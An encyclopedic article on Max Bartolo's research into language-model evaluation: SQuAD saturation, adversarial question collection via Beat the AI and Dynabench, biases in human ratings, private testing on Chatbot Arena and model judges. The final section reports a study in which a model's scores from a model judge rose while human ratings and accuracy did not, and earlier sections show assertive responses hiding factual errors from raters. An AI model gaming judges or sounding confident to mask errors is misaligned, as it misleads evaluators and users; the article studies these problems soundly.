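# Max Bartolo on benchmark saturation and robust evaluation of language models

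## Who Max Bartolo is and what he argues

Max Bartolo is a computer scientist who works on language models, the AI systems that read and write text, and especially on how to test them. Researchers mostly compare these models by their scores on benchmarks, each of which consists of a task, a set of questions and an agreed way of marking the answers. Since 2020 Bartolo and his co-authors have argued that these scores make models look more capable than they are. They want people to keep writing new questions that current models get wrong. They have also questioned the human ratings that developers use when there is no answer key.

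### Career and positions

Bartolo's early work, at the start-up Bloomsbury AI, was on machine reading, which means getting a program to answer questions about a text. In *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*, Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018) looked at questions whose answers are not in the text. For example, someone working in Canada wants to know whether to carry on paying UK National Insurance. The government's web page gives only a rule, and a system has to apply it to that person's case, often after asking for more details. Much of Bartolo's later work also deals with the difference between finding words on a page and understanding them.

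He took his doctorate at University College London (UCL) under Pontus Stenetorp and Sebastian Riedel. By 2021 Riedel also had a post at Facebook AI Research, and Bartolo joined researchers there to build Dynabench, a web platform where people try to fool current models. According to the speaker biography for his Cambridge seminar *10 Slides on Human Feedback* (2024), he then co-chaired the Dynabench working group at MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. He also led the post-training team for the Command models at Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and teach it to follow instructions, often with the help of human ratings, so Bartolo has used the methods he criticises.

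Bartolo's criticism of fixed tests first appears in *Beat the AI* (2020), written with Roberts and colleagues. They cited growing evidence that models could do well on the leading reading test by relying on superficial cues, such as words shared by the question and the passage. Most of that evidence came from other groups, but they added an experiment in which people wrote questions meant to defeat the models. In *Dynabench* (2021), Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues said more bluntly that standard evaluation methods "overstate the ability of our models". They proposed dynamic testing, in which people write new examples to challenge the best available models over repeated rounds. Bartolo's position on human ratings dates from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), in which Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo argued that a single quality rating gives too little weight to whether a response is true.

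These positions are less radical than they can sound. Kiela and colleagues advised researchers to keep scoring models on every earlier round and on any good fixed test. Hosking and colleagues called human evaluation necessary but objected to treating it as conclusive. Bartolo's Cambridge abstract begins with the "critical role" of human feedback in improving language models.

Nearly all of this is joint work, so it is hard to say how much of any argument is Bartolo's. The bibliography database CSAuthors, on its page *Max Bartolo*, counts at least 32 papers between 2018 and 2025. He is first of five authors on *Beat the AI*, second of nineteen on *Dynabench* and last of three on the paper about human feedback. Few sources present his views alone. They include the Cambridge abstract and another for an Edinburgh seminar, *Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection and LLMs* (2024), in which Bartolo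 wrote that models trained on adversarial questions are considerably harder for people to fool, but conceded that each such question costs more to collect. The longest source is an 83-minute interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Metacast's *Reasoning, Robustness, and Human Feedback in AI* (2025) gives a timed list of its topics.

### How a reading benchmark works

The 2020 argument is based on a test called SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. For *SQuAD* (2016), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. The answer to each question is a run of words in the passage, so SQuAD tests extractive question answering, in which the model marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage instead of writing its own.

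The system has no list of options to choose from. As *Text Simplification for Comprehension-based Question-Answering* (2021) points out, it must pick from all possible spans in the passage, though a span is still easier to mark than a free-form answer. A passage of n words contains n(n + 1)/2 spans, so a 120-word paragraph offers 7,260 candidates. Most are far too long to be plausible, since the answers in SQuAD average under three words.

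Marking works in two ways. Exact match gives credit only if the model's span is the same as a reference answer, the one that a human marked. The F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

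Suppose the reference answer is "New York" and the model answers "New York City". Two of the model's three words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both of the reference's words are in the model's answer, so recall is 1. F1 is then (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, or 80%. Exact match would give this answer zero, which seems harsh. If a question has several reference answers, the model gets its highest score against any of them, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions.

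F1 measures shared words, though, and so measures understanding only indirectly. If the model had answered "New Jersey", half the words would have matched in each direction, and the wrong state would have earned 50%. "NYC" would have earned nothing. Such oddities probably matter little for ranking models over thousands of short answers.

A benchmark also needs a point of comparison, usually human performance. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported an F1 of 86.8% for humans, 51.0% for their own first model and 20% for a simple baseline. Later the same year, Trischler, Wang and colleagues reported in *NewsQA* (2016) that the best published model had reached 77.8%. By 2020, Bartolo and colleagues had trained BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models of the time, to 90.3% and 93.6%.

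RoBERTa's 93.6% on SQuAD beats the human scores reported for the test, but those scores depend on who is tested and how. Trischler and colleagues gave the SQuAD team's human figure as 90.5%, and got only 80.7% when they measured it by a different method. A claim of "superhuman" reading also rests on a comparison with crowdworkers, whose answer spans may differ from the reference by only a word or two.

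The questions were also easier than they look. Bartolo and colleagues sorted 100 of them by what they required of a reader, and in 57 the passage stated the answer almost word for word. For example, a passage might say, "The bridge opened in 1932, and the city named it after a former mayor," and the question might be, "When did the bridge open?" A program that has learned to respond to "when" with a date will answer 1932, the only date in the passage, without knowing what a bridge is. Every question in the original SQuAD also had an answer in its passage, so a model never had to notice when the answer was missing. A second version in 2018 added questions that the passage didn't answer.

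### Ratings and leaderboards

Much of what people now want from a language model has no reference answer. There are many good ways to summarise a news article or describe a product, and word overlap with any one of them is a poor measure of quality. Developers therefore ask people to judge the responses. Hosking and colleagues use the term "preference score" for a single judgement of a response's overall quality, which can be an absolute rating, say from 1 to 5, or a choice between two responses to the same prompt. The score is useful because it can cover everything a reader might care about. Because it combines all of this, it doesn't show why the reader preferred one response or what faults the reader overlooked.

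A leaderboard is a public ranking of models. Many list benchmark scores, while others use votes. On those, a visitor types in a request, two models whose names are hidden respond, and the visitor picks the better response. The operators then turn many thousands of votes into one rating per model, commonly with a formula like the one for rating chess players. On the usual chess scale, voters should prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time. The ratings have no maximum and are relative, based on how often a model beats the others on the board with whatever requests visitors happened to type.

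### Saturation and robustness

Fixed tests have a maximum score, and models reach it. In the field's looser usage, a benchmark is "saturated" once models match people on it. Kiela and colleagues charted saturation in roughly this sense, with human performance as the threshold. Their example was GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018. It saturated within a year, although its makers had judged that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", meaning the techniques of the day for reusing what a model learned on one task in another.

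Akhtar and Reuel give a stricter and more useful definition in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). A benchmark is saturated when its scores approach the highest level attainable in practice and it can no longer statistically distinguish the best models. Their index compares the spread of scores among the top models with the uncertainty in those scores. For example, if one model gets 95.0% on a test of 1,000 questions and another gets 95.6%, the gap is six questions. A different draw of 1,000 similar questions would typically shift either score by about 0.7 points, so this test can't show which model is better. Akhtar and Reuel applied their index to 60 text benchmarks that major developers cite in their technical reports and found high or very high saturation in 29.

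Stagnation resembles saturation in a table of results because the leading models' scores are also close together, but they are well below the ceiling. If five models all score around 30% on a test that careful people pass easily, the models have stopped improving on a test that could still measure plenty of progress. Akhtar and Reuel's example is the first version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark on which scores spread out after developers changed how they built models. A saturated test cannot recover in that way because a better model has almost no room to score higher.

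By this stricter definition, a test is not useless just because models score above humans on it. BERT and RoBERTa were 3.3 points apart on SQuAD, over more than 10,000 questions, where chance accounts for a few tenths of a point at most, so the test could still rank them. It could not show whether either model read as well as its score suggested, and that would have been just as doubtful at 78% as at 93%. Saturation and overstatement are separate faults, though writing about benchmarks often conflates them. Harder questions fix saturation for a while, but they don't fix overstatement if they can also be answered from superficial cues.

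Detecting overstatement requires changing the questions and seeing what happens to the score. Robustness is how well a model keeps performing when someone rewords its inputs, makes them harder or draws them from a new source. Kiela and colleagues cite work in which adding a relevant sentence to the passage was enough to fool question-answering models. In the invented example, that sentence might be "The tunnel opened in 1951." It wouldn't affect a human reader, but a program that was only looking for a date would now find two.

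Models can also fail by keeping the same answer when the meaning of a question changes. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020), Welbl, Minervini, Bartolo and colleagues altered the meaning of questions and searched for versions to which a model still gave its old answer, with even higher probability than before. For example, a model that correctly answers "1932" when asked when a bridge opened might give the same answer with more confidence when asked about a tunnel the passage never mentions. They found this weakness in models trained on the 2018 version of SQuAD and in models trained on NewsQA, a similar dataset built on news articles. Training on altered questions reduced it substantially. It also improved results on test data that differed from the training data, by as much as 10.9 F1 points over a conventional model. This gain is some evidence that the conventional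 models had relied on cues peculiar to their training sets, and that at least part of the problem could be fixed.

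## Testing models with questions written to defeat them

Rewording a question can show that a model relies on superficial cues, but a researcher has to guess beforehand which changes will make it fail. Bartolo and his co-authors instead asked people to write questions that would make a working model fail. Each person sees the model's answer immediately and can use what they learn in the next attempt. Researchers call this model the "model in the loop". Repeating the process in rounds, with a better model each time, is called dynamic adversarial data collection. The resulting questions can be used to test or train models, but a set that is good for one purpose may be poor for the other.

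### The "Beat the AI" experiment

For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues gave crowdworkers Wikipedia passages from SQuAD. Each worker read a passage, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer. The model received the passage and question and selected its own answer from the text. Software then computed the F1 score between the two answers. If the score was above 40%, the model won and the worker had to try again. Otherwise, the question went forward for checking.

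Suppose a passage says, "The bridge opened in 1932 and the tunnel in 1951." If a worker asks when the tunnel opened, the model will probably answer correctly. The worker might then ask, "Which crossing could nobody use in 1940?" and highlight "tunnel" as the answer. If the model returns "bridge", the worker has beaten it with a question that requires comparing dates.

The 40% threshold is a compromise. It is low enough for "New York City" to count as a match for "New York", but the model would also win with "New Jersey", which scores 50%. However, a model that returns a five-word span containing the correct one-word answer scores only 33% and loses.

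Three other people then tried to answer each question reserved for tuning or testing. Bartolo and colleagues kept a question if at least one of these answers matched the original. They kept about 88% of the questions written against the weakest model and 83% of those written against the strongest, and acknowledged that this check would also remove some valid questions.

They ran the procedure separately against three models trained on SQuAD. BiDAF, from 2017, predates the transformer, the design behind current language models, while BERT and RoBERTa are transformers. Workers wrote 12,000 questions against each model, of which 10,000 were for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing.

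| Model in the loop | Model's F1 on SQuAD | Attempts that beat the model | Non-experts' F1 on the resulting test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5% | 59.4% | 78.5% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| RoBERTa | 93.6% | 44.0% | 73.7% |

The gap between RoBERTa's 93.6% F1 and the 56% of attempts that failed to beat it doesn't measure how much harder the new questions are. F1 averages partial credit, whereas an attempt to beat the model either succeeds or fails. SQuAD's question writers also had no model to aim at, while these workers were paid for beating one and could exploit a weakness again once they had found it. The beat rates also seem to include questions that later failed the check. If 17% of the questions that beat RoBERTa were unanswerable, as in the checked portions, its beat rate would fall from 44.0% to about 36%.

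From BiDAF to RoBERTa, the gap to a perfect SQuAD score shrank by more than two thirds, from 22.5 points to 6.4, while the workers' success rate at defeating the models fell by only about a quarter. The comparison is only suggestive because the scales are so different, but it is what we would expect if much of the progress on SQuAD came from handling its easy questions better.

The content of the questions is stronger evidence. The passage gave the answer almost word for word for only 8% of the questions written against BiDAF, compared with 57% of the SQuAD sample. The new questions used more paraphrase and more often required readers to use outside knowledge or combine facts from different places. SQuAD had hardly tested some of these skills.

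Some of the added difficulty affected people too, as the last column shows, so some questions that defeat a strong model are probably just hard or ambiguous. But even after training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored 52.7% on the test questions written to defeat it, 21 points below the non-experts.

Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. BERT's test set contained only questions that had beaten it, so the original model scored 0% on exact match, and its F1 was 5.3%. The retrained copies averaged 18.9% on exact match and 29.4% on F1. They made different mistakes from the original, though there is no reason to think they were better readers, so each dataset partly reflected the quirks of a single training run. Bartolo and colleagues suggested putting several models in the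 loop at once.

### Dynabench

A fixed set of adversarial questions also becomes less challenging as models improve. With the extra training, RoBERTa reached 74.1% on the questions written against BiDAF, close to the non-experts' 78.5%. Dynabench was an attempt to replace such static benchmarks with one whose questions people keep renewing.

Kiela and colleagues argued that models were saturating static benchmarks faster and faster. Models had once taken decades to pass estimates of human performance, but now routinely did so within a few years. Models already topped the ranking on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE. Kiela and colleagues therefore planned for saturation by proposing a process that would run in rounds. In each round, other people would verify the model errors that the question writers had found, and developers would use the results to evaluate models and train better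 ones for the next round.

The platform opened with four tasks: natural language inference (deciding whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open), question answering, sentiment analysis (labelling a text as positive, negative or neutral) and hate speech detection. The question answering task continued *Beat the AI*, whose 36,000 questions formed the task's first round. For each task, Kiela and colleagues reported a validated model error rate, which is the number of model errors that other people confirmed divided by the number of examples.

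| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues took these rates as clear evidence that language processing was "far from solved". That seems right for 2021, but the rates support it less directly than they appear to. They come from people who were trying to cause errors, and there is no matching figure for how often a determined questioner could get a human to answer wrongly. The rates also can't show which task is hardest, because the models and interfaces differed between tasks.

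Kiela and colleagues defended the focus on making models fail by arguing that the worst case matters more than the average one when people rely on a system in a critical setting. They thought the main obstacle to adoption would be that scores from different rounds are not comparable, but replied that machine translation researchers already accept this when they use new test sets from year to year. That works for ranking one year's models, but measuring progress also requires running old models on new questions. They planned to make this possible by having developers upload their models to the platform, which could then score them automatically.

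They conceded that people trying to fool a model may write unnatural text. But in the sentiment task, workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than workers who started from scratch, so better instructions can help. They could not fully answer the objection that future models can't be used when the data is collected, but they hoped that a group of current models with different designs would be a good enough substitute.

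The method was even harder to apply to free-form writing, because it needs a clear way to decide that the model was wrong. One of their suggestions was to ask the annotator whether the output was good enough, which would replace the answer key with a human rating.

### Whether a collection of failures is a fair test

Bowman and Dahl (2021) made the most serious criticism of adversarial testing in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, arguing that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They agreed that benchmarks were broken. As they recounted, SuperGLUE's organisers invited researchers to submit tasks in 2019 but had to exclude most of them because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers. By 2021 models had effectively saturated the eight tasks that had left clear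 room for progress.

Their first worry was that such a test rewards models for being different from the one used to build it. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 questions, with no overlap. A test built from the first model's failures would give that model zero and the second 100%, although they are equally good. A developer could therefore climb the ranking without improving anything, for example by avoiding the first model's training data. The retraining result in *Beat the AI* shows a milder version of this effect, since a new random start alone raised BERT's exact match score by about 19 points.

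Keeping only the questions that the model in the loop gets wrong also removes whatever that model already does well from the test. If it handles negation perfectly, questions that depend on negation will disappear. A later model that handles negation badly would lose no points for it. Bowman and Dahl wanted a benchmark to cover the full range of language that a task involves, so that a higher score means a better model.

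Dynabench's safeguards only partly address these points. Using several models in the loop makes the test depend less on one model's quirks, but it still leaves out anything that all of them get right. Good static tests, which Kiela and colleagues advise keeping in use, would cover what is left out, but researchers have to build them, as Bowman and Dahl were asking them to do.

Their own proposal called for broad coverage, reliable labels, enough questions to separate good models and some way to discourage social bias. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimated that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions about how fast people work.

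The criticism applies mainly to storing one model's failures and then scoring other models on them. It applies less to having people attack each model separately and comparing how often they succeed, because then every model faces questions aimed at its own weaknesses. On this point, Bowman and Dahl held a view close to the Dynabench team's. They thought periodic competitions could compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems, alongside frequent testing on a conventional benchmark.

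### Training on adversarial questions

Kiela and colleagues considered a model in the loop obviously useful for evaluation, but were less sure that the resulting data was good for training in general. *Beat the AI* had given some grounds for optimism. When Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 SQuAD questions, it scored 22.1% on the questions written to defeat it. It scored 41.0% when they trained it on the same number of questions written against RoBERTa, and 39.9% when the training questions were written against the much weaker BiDAF. Adversarial questions can therefore stay useful for training after the model they were written to defeat is obsolete.

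RoBERTa did worse on ordinary questions when trained only on questions written to defeat it. Its F1 on SQuAD was 72.1%, compared with 82.8% after training on SQuAD. The loss disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues combined those questions with the full SQuAD training set. BiDAF, the weakest model, hardly benefited from training on questions written to defeat it. It did worse on such questions when trained on similar ones than when trained on SQuAD.

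These comparisons used SQuAD questions that other workers had written years earlier. For a cleaner test, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to beat. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse on most of the tests that people had written without a model in the loop. Random assignment rules out differences between the two groups of workers as the explanation. Kaushik and Kiela had both worked on Dynabench themselves. Their result gives reason to doubt that training on adversarial questions makes a model more robust across the board, though it does not show that such questions are bad tests.

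In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few. They collected natural language inference data over 20 rounds, using ten paragraphs from old books. Three groups of workers each wrote 11,000 statements. The first worked without a model, the second against a model that never changed, and the third against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Researchers separately wrote about 1,000 test statements on the same paragraphs, also without a model.

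For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the most accurate model. By round 20 the order had reversed, and the model trained on the third group's data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged the adversarial statements better value because the accuracy of models trained on ordinary data had levelled off.

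This answers only part of the objection, because the test used the same ten paragraphs as the training data. On two outside datasets, the models from all three groups performed about the same as one another and as the model they started from. Many rounds can evidently teach a model more about the paragraphs it trains on, but Wallace and colleagues found no sign that this improved its performance on other material.

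In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) report a result that does conflict with that of Kaushik and colleagues. They also assigned workers at random, and trained models on 2,000 questions of each kind. On MRQA, a collection of question-answering datasets from varied sources, adversarial training gave an F1 of 58.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. They cautioned that their training sets were small and that adversarial data tends to help more when data is scarce.

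Another difference is that they paid a bonus for fooling the model but did not require it. Fewer than 2% of the adversarial questions succeeded, so the benefit can hardly have come from those few. This fits Kaushik and colleagues' earlier suggestion that trying to fool a model might matter more than succeeding. Perhaps the attempt leads people to write more varied questions.

### Cost

Kiela and colleagues put the cost of collecting and checking an adversarial inference example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 per example for two conventional datasets. They expected the cost to rise as models improved, but thought the examples would stay useful for longer. Bartolo and his co-authors then tried two ways to reduce this cost.

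The first was to have a model write most of the questions. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) used one model to pick out possible answers in Wikipedia passages. A second model, trained on both SQuAD and the *Beat the AI* questions, wrote a question for each answer. A final step discarded doubtful pairs or corrected their answers. New crowdworkers fooled a model trained on both the synthetic and human-written data 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the synthetic data. The model trained with synthetic data also did better on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets.

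The synthetic questions could not replace the human ones. In an early comparison, Bartolo and colleagues found that a model trained without human-written questions scored 21.2 F1 points lower on the questions written against BERT than a model trained on human adversarial data. The method also makes training cheaper but testing more expensive, because workers need more attempts to find a failure. They need about six at a 17.6% success rate and about eleven at 8.8%.

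The second approach, in *Models in the Loop*, kept people in charge but gave them a generative annotation assistant, a model that suggests questions for the worker to accept, edit or ignore. By then workers needed the help, because the model they were trying to fool had already been trained on synthetic data. Without the assistant, they fooled it only 1.86% of the time and spent a median of 81 minutes per confirmed failure.

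In one of the best settings, the assistant suggested both a question and its answer, and favoured suggestions that the target model already got wrong. The success rate rose to 9.46%, and the time per model failure fell to about 11 minutes. Workers took 44 seconds to write each question instead of 62. Compared with a model trained on questions from unaided workers, one trained on these questions scored 3.4 F1 points higher on the questions written against RoBERTa but 3.6 lower on MRQA.

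The assistants create a difficulty for testing that Bartolo and colleagues did not discuss. The target model was the same in every setting, but its measured error rate rose fivefold when the workers had better tools. A validated error rate therefore depends on the attackers as well as the model, and two models' rates are comparable only if people with the same skills, tools and incentives attacked both.

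## Why human ratings and leaderboards can mislead

People can confirm that a model has failed only if they agree on what counts as a wrong answer. Open-ended writing has no answer key, and a human-written example is a poor substitute because it may be no better than the model's text. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate texts for overall quality, and two of the four models scored higher than the human-written examples. Developers therefore rely on preference scores and also train models on them, so a bias in the scores can affect how models behave as well as how they rank.

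### What a quality rating leaves out

Hosking and colleagues wanted to know which faults a single preference score picks up. They collected 900 texts, some from the four models and some human-written, in which the task was to summarise a news article, describe a product or answer a "how to" question. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
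- acting like a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misstating information given in the request
- self-contradiction

A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Keeping the groups apart was sensible because people who had just checked for errors gave quality ratings that correlated more strongly with those errors.

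Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the quality rating from the errors:

predicted rating = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here b is the predicted rating of an error-free text, each e is 1 if the text contains that type of error and 0 if not, and each w is the number of points that error takes off the rating. Refusals lower the rating the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lower it much less, and four of the ten error types got no weight.

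We can learn little from the four zeros, because those errors were also the rarest. The method, lasso regression, penalises large weights. In its usual form, if the errors are unrelated, it takes α/(p(1 − p)) points off the weight of an error found in a share p of the texts. Hosking and colleagues set α to 0.01, so an error found in 1% of texts would have to lower the rating by about a full point to get any weight. Raters might care a great deal about harmful content without it showing up in these weights. The result for refusals is more convincing. Refusals appeared in about 2% of texts and factual errors in about 6%, so the penalty took more off the weight for refusals, yet their weight was still the largest.

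The low weight on factual errors seems more likely to mean that raters didn't notice the errors than that they care little about the truth. The instructions told quality raters to imagine they had sent the request and to say how happy they would be with each response. Only the error checkers were told to look facts up. Quality raters earned 30 pence for each pair of responses, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than a minute and a half on two texts. The cause makes no difference to a developer who uses the scores to choose a model, but it matters for fixing the problem, because raters who overlook errors can be given more time and better sources.

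Even the error checkers had trouble judging factual accuracy separately from a response's other qualities. As an attention check, some pairs included a response that the model had written for a different request. Raters correctly scored the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, which don't depend on the request. Apparently a bad overall impression made them suspect other faults.

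### Confident style and missed errors

A good impression might likewise hide errors. For example, "The bridge opened in 1935" sounds more authoritative than "I think it opened in the early 1930s", but if the year was 1932, only the second is right. To test this, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use very simple language, or to use very complex language. Together with a fifth set in the models' normal style, they collected 1,500 responses. They used the same models as before, plus Meta's Llama 2, but no human-written texts.

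A change of style could also change how many errors a response really contains. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked 300 responses themselves and treated their own labels as "expert" ones. These are the shares of responses marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Style requested | Crowdworkers | The authors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
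| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

As responses became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors while the authors found more. In the assertive responses, the authors found errors at eleven times the rate that crowdworkers did. The complexity of the responses made little difference to how many errors crowdworkers reported.

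The "experts" were the authors themselves, who were testing their own hypothesis and could tell the style of each response by reading it. They acknowledged that their labels were not strictly unbiased. The sample was also small. The 300 responses were spread over five styles, so each of the authors' rates comes from about 60 responses, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three responses. The contrast between cautious and assertive responses is harder to attribute to chance, but length might also explain it. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they had less to get wrong and were easier to check. I'm fairly confident that crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors, but less confident about how much of this was due to tone.

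Responses that raters found more assertive also tended to get higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), as did those they found more complex (0.53). Hosking and colleagues pointed out that good responses may simply come across as more assertive. This is more likely because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a persuasive response is already close to a good one. The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause. Asking for assertive or complex language raised quality ratings slightly, and asking for caution produced the lowest ratings. However, asking for caution also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals.

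If people reward an assertive tone, training on their ratings could make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues looked for this effect in Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method adjusts a model to produce responses people are likely to rate highly. At a given level of quality, Llama 2 was more assertive than the other models. Cohere's Command 52B was the least assertive, and the researchers called it the most "humble".

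This comparison is weak evidence. Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, though by a different technique, and the two models came from different companies and differed in size. Llama 2 ran with a standing instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest, while Cohere's template is undisclosed. Blunsom and Bartolo both worked at Cohere, whose model got the favourable result. Hosking and colleagues called the evidence preliminary and suggested repeating the test with models built on the same base.

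Hosking and colleagues still considered human evaluation necessary. They thought that trained, well-motivated raters or careful aggregation of several people's judgements might reduce the problems, but they didn't test these remedies. Their first study already averaged four quality ratings per text, and factual errors still had little effect on the results. Averaging can reduce the influence of one rater's quirks, but it can't correct a mistake that most raters share.

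### How the choice of raters changes the ranking

Even careful raters may want different things from a model. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models, using an interface built on Dynabench. Bartolo, one of twelve authors, advised on the analysis and helped with manual labelling. Participants chose their own topics, but the instructions steered some conversations towards personal values or controversial subjects. At the start of each conversation, up to four models responded, and the participant rated each response on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

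The ranking depended on who was rating and what they talked about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall. A small Llama model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven among those in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those without a set theme, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite.

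Some of these shifts may be noise. Kirk and colleagues found that random groups of 100 people couldn't clearly separate the ten best models. They aimed for at least 300 people each from the UK and the US, which leaves no more than about 900 for the rest of the world. All the participants spoke English, and the models were told to limit responses to 50 words, so the results might not carry over to other languages or longer answers.

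A larger sample would reduce the noise, but people would still prefer different models, and a single ranking hides that disagreement regardless of the quality of the individual ratings. In the US sample, the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time, even though it competed with at most three others. Choosing a model by one group's ratings also tended to leave people outside that group less satisfied.

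### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Public leaderboards have less control over who does the rating. For example, anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023. When Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to Arena's votes, OpenAI's GPT models did much better than they had in PRISM. Arena's users ask more about coding and other practical tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

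Developers can also influence the results through the models they enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data covering two million Arena contests. They found that a few large developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The study came from Cohere Labs, Cohere's research group, and several universities and institutes, and Bartolo was not an author.

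Picking the highest-scoring of many versions of a model inflates its rating even if all the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes, chance alone would typically shift a version's rating by about 6 points, so the luckiest of 27 identical versions would be rated about 13 points too high. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of contests instead of 50%. LMArena added that the advantage fades as a released model collects new votes, and that a much larger figure, over 100 points, came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores.

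LMArena's estimate looks reasonable for the part of the advantage that comes from luck. But voters may consistently prefer some versions to others, and new votes won't remove the advantage this creates. LMArena regards that advantage as a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model. This is true if voters' choices reflect quality, but if voters also reward an assertive tone or miss factual errors, private testing helps developers find the version that benefits most from those habits.

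Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said it would add the publicly released version to the leaderboard. In separate research described on its blog, LMArena found that its ranking changed when it controlled for the length and formatting of responses.

Singh and colleagues also argued that large developers get more of Arena's data, estimating that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. LMArena objected that the researchers had put open models at only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about what counts as "open". Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are public. Together these make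 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues said they began their study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than commercial rivals. LMArena was defending its own service, though it accepted some criticism. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, LMArena planned to label the released model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

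### Models as judges

Singh and colleagues reported that training on Arena data could raise a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this experiment involved no human votes. It used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions on which another language model picks the better response. Developers often use model judges because they are much cheaper than people. But many of these judges learn from human preferences, so they can inherit the raters' biases. They can also add their own, such as a preference for longer responses or for text they wrote.

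Bartolo was the last of six authors on *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which showed that a model's scores from a model judge could rise while its average human rating barely moved, from 6.22 to 6.24 out of 10, and its accuracy on maths and reasoning questions did not improve. Bavaresco (2025) likewise concluded that researchers should check model judges carefully against human judgements before using them.

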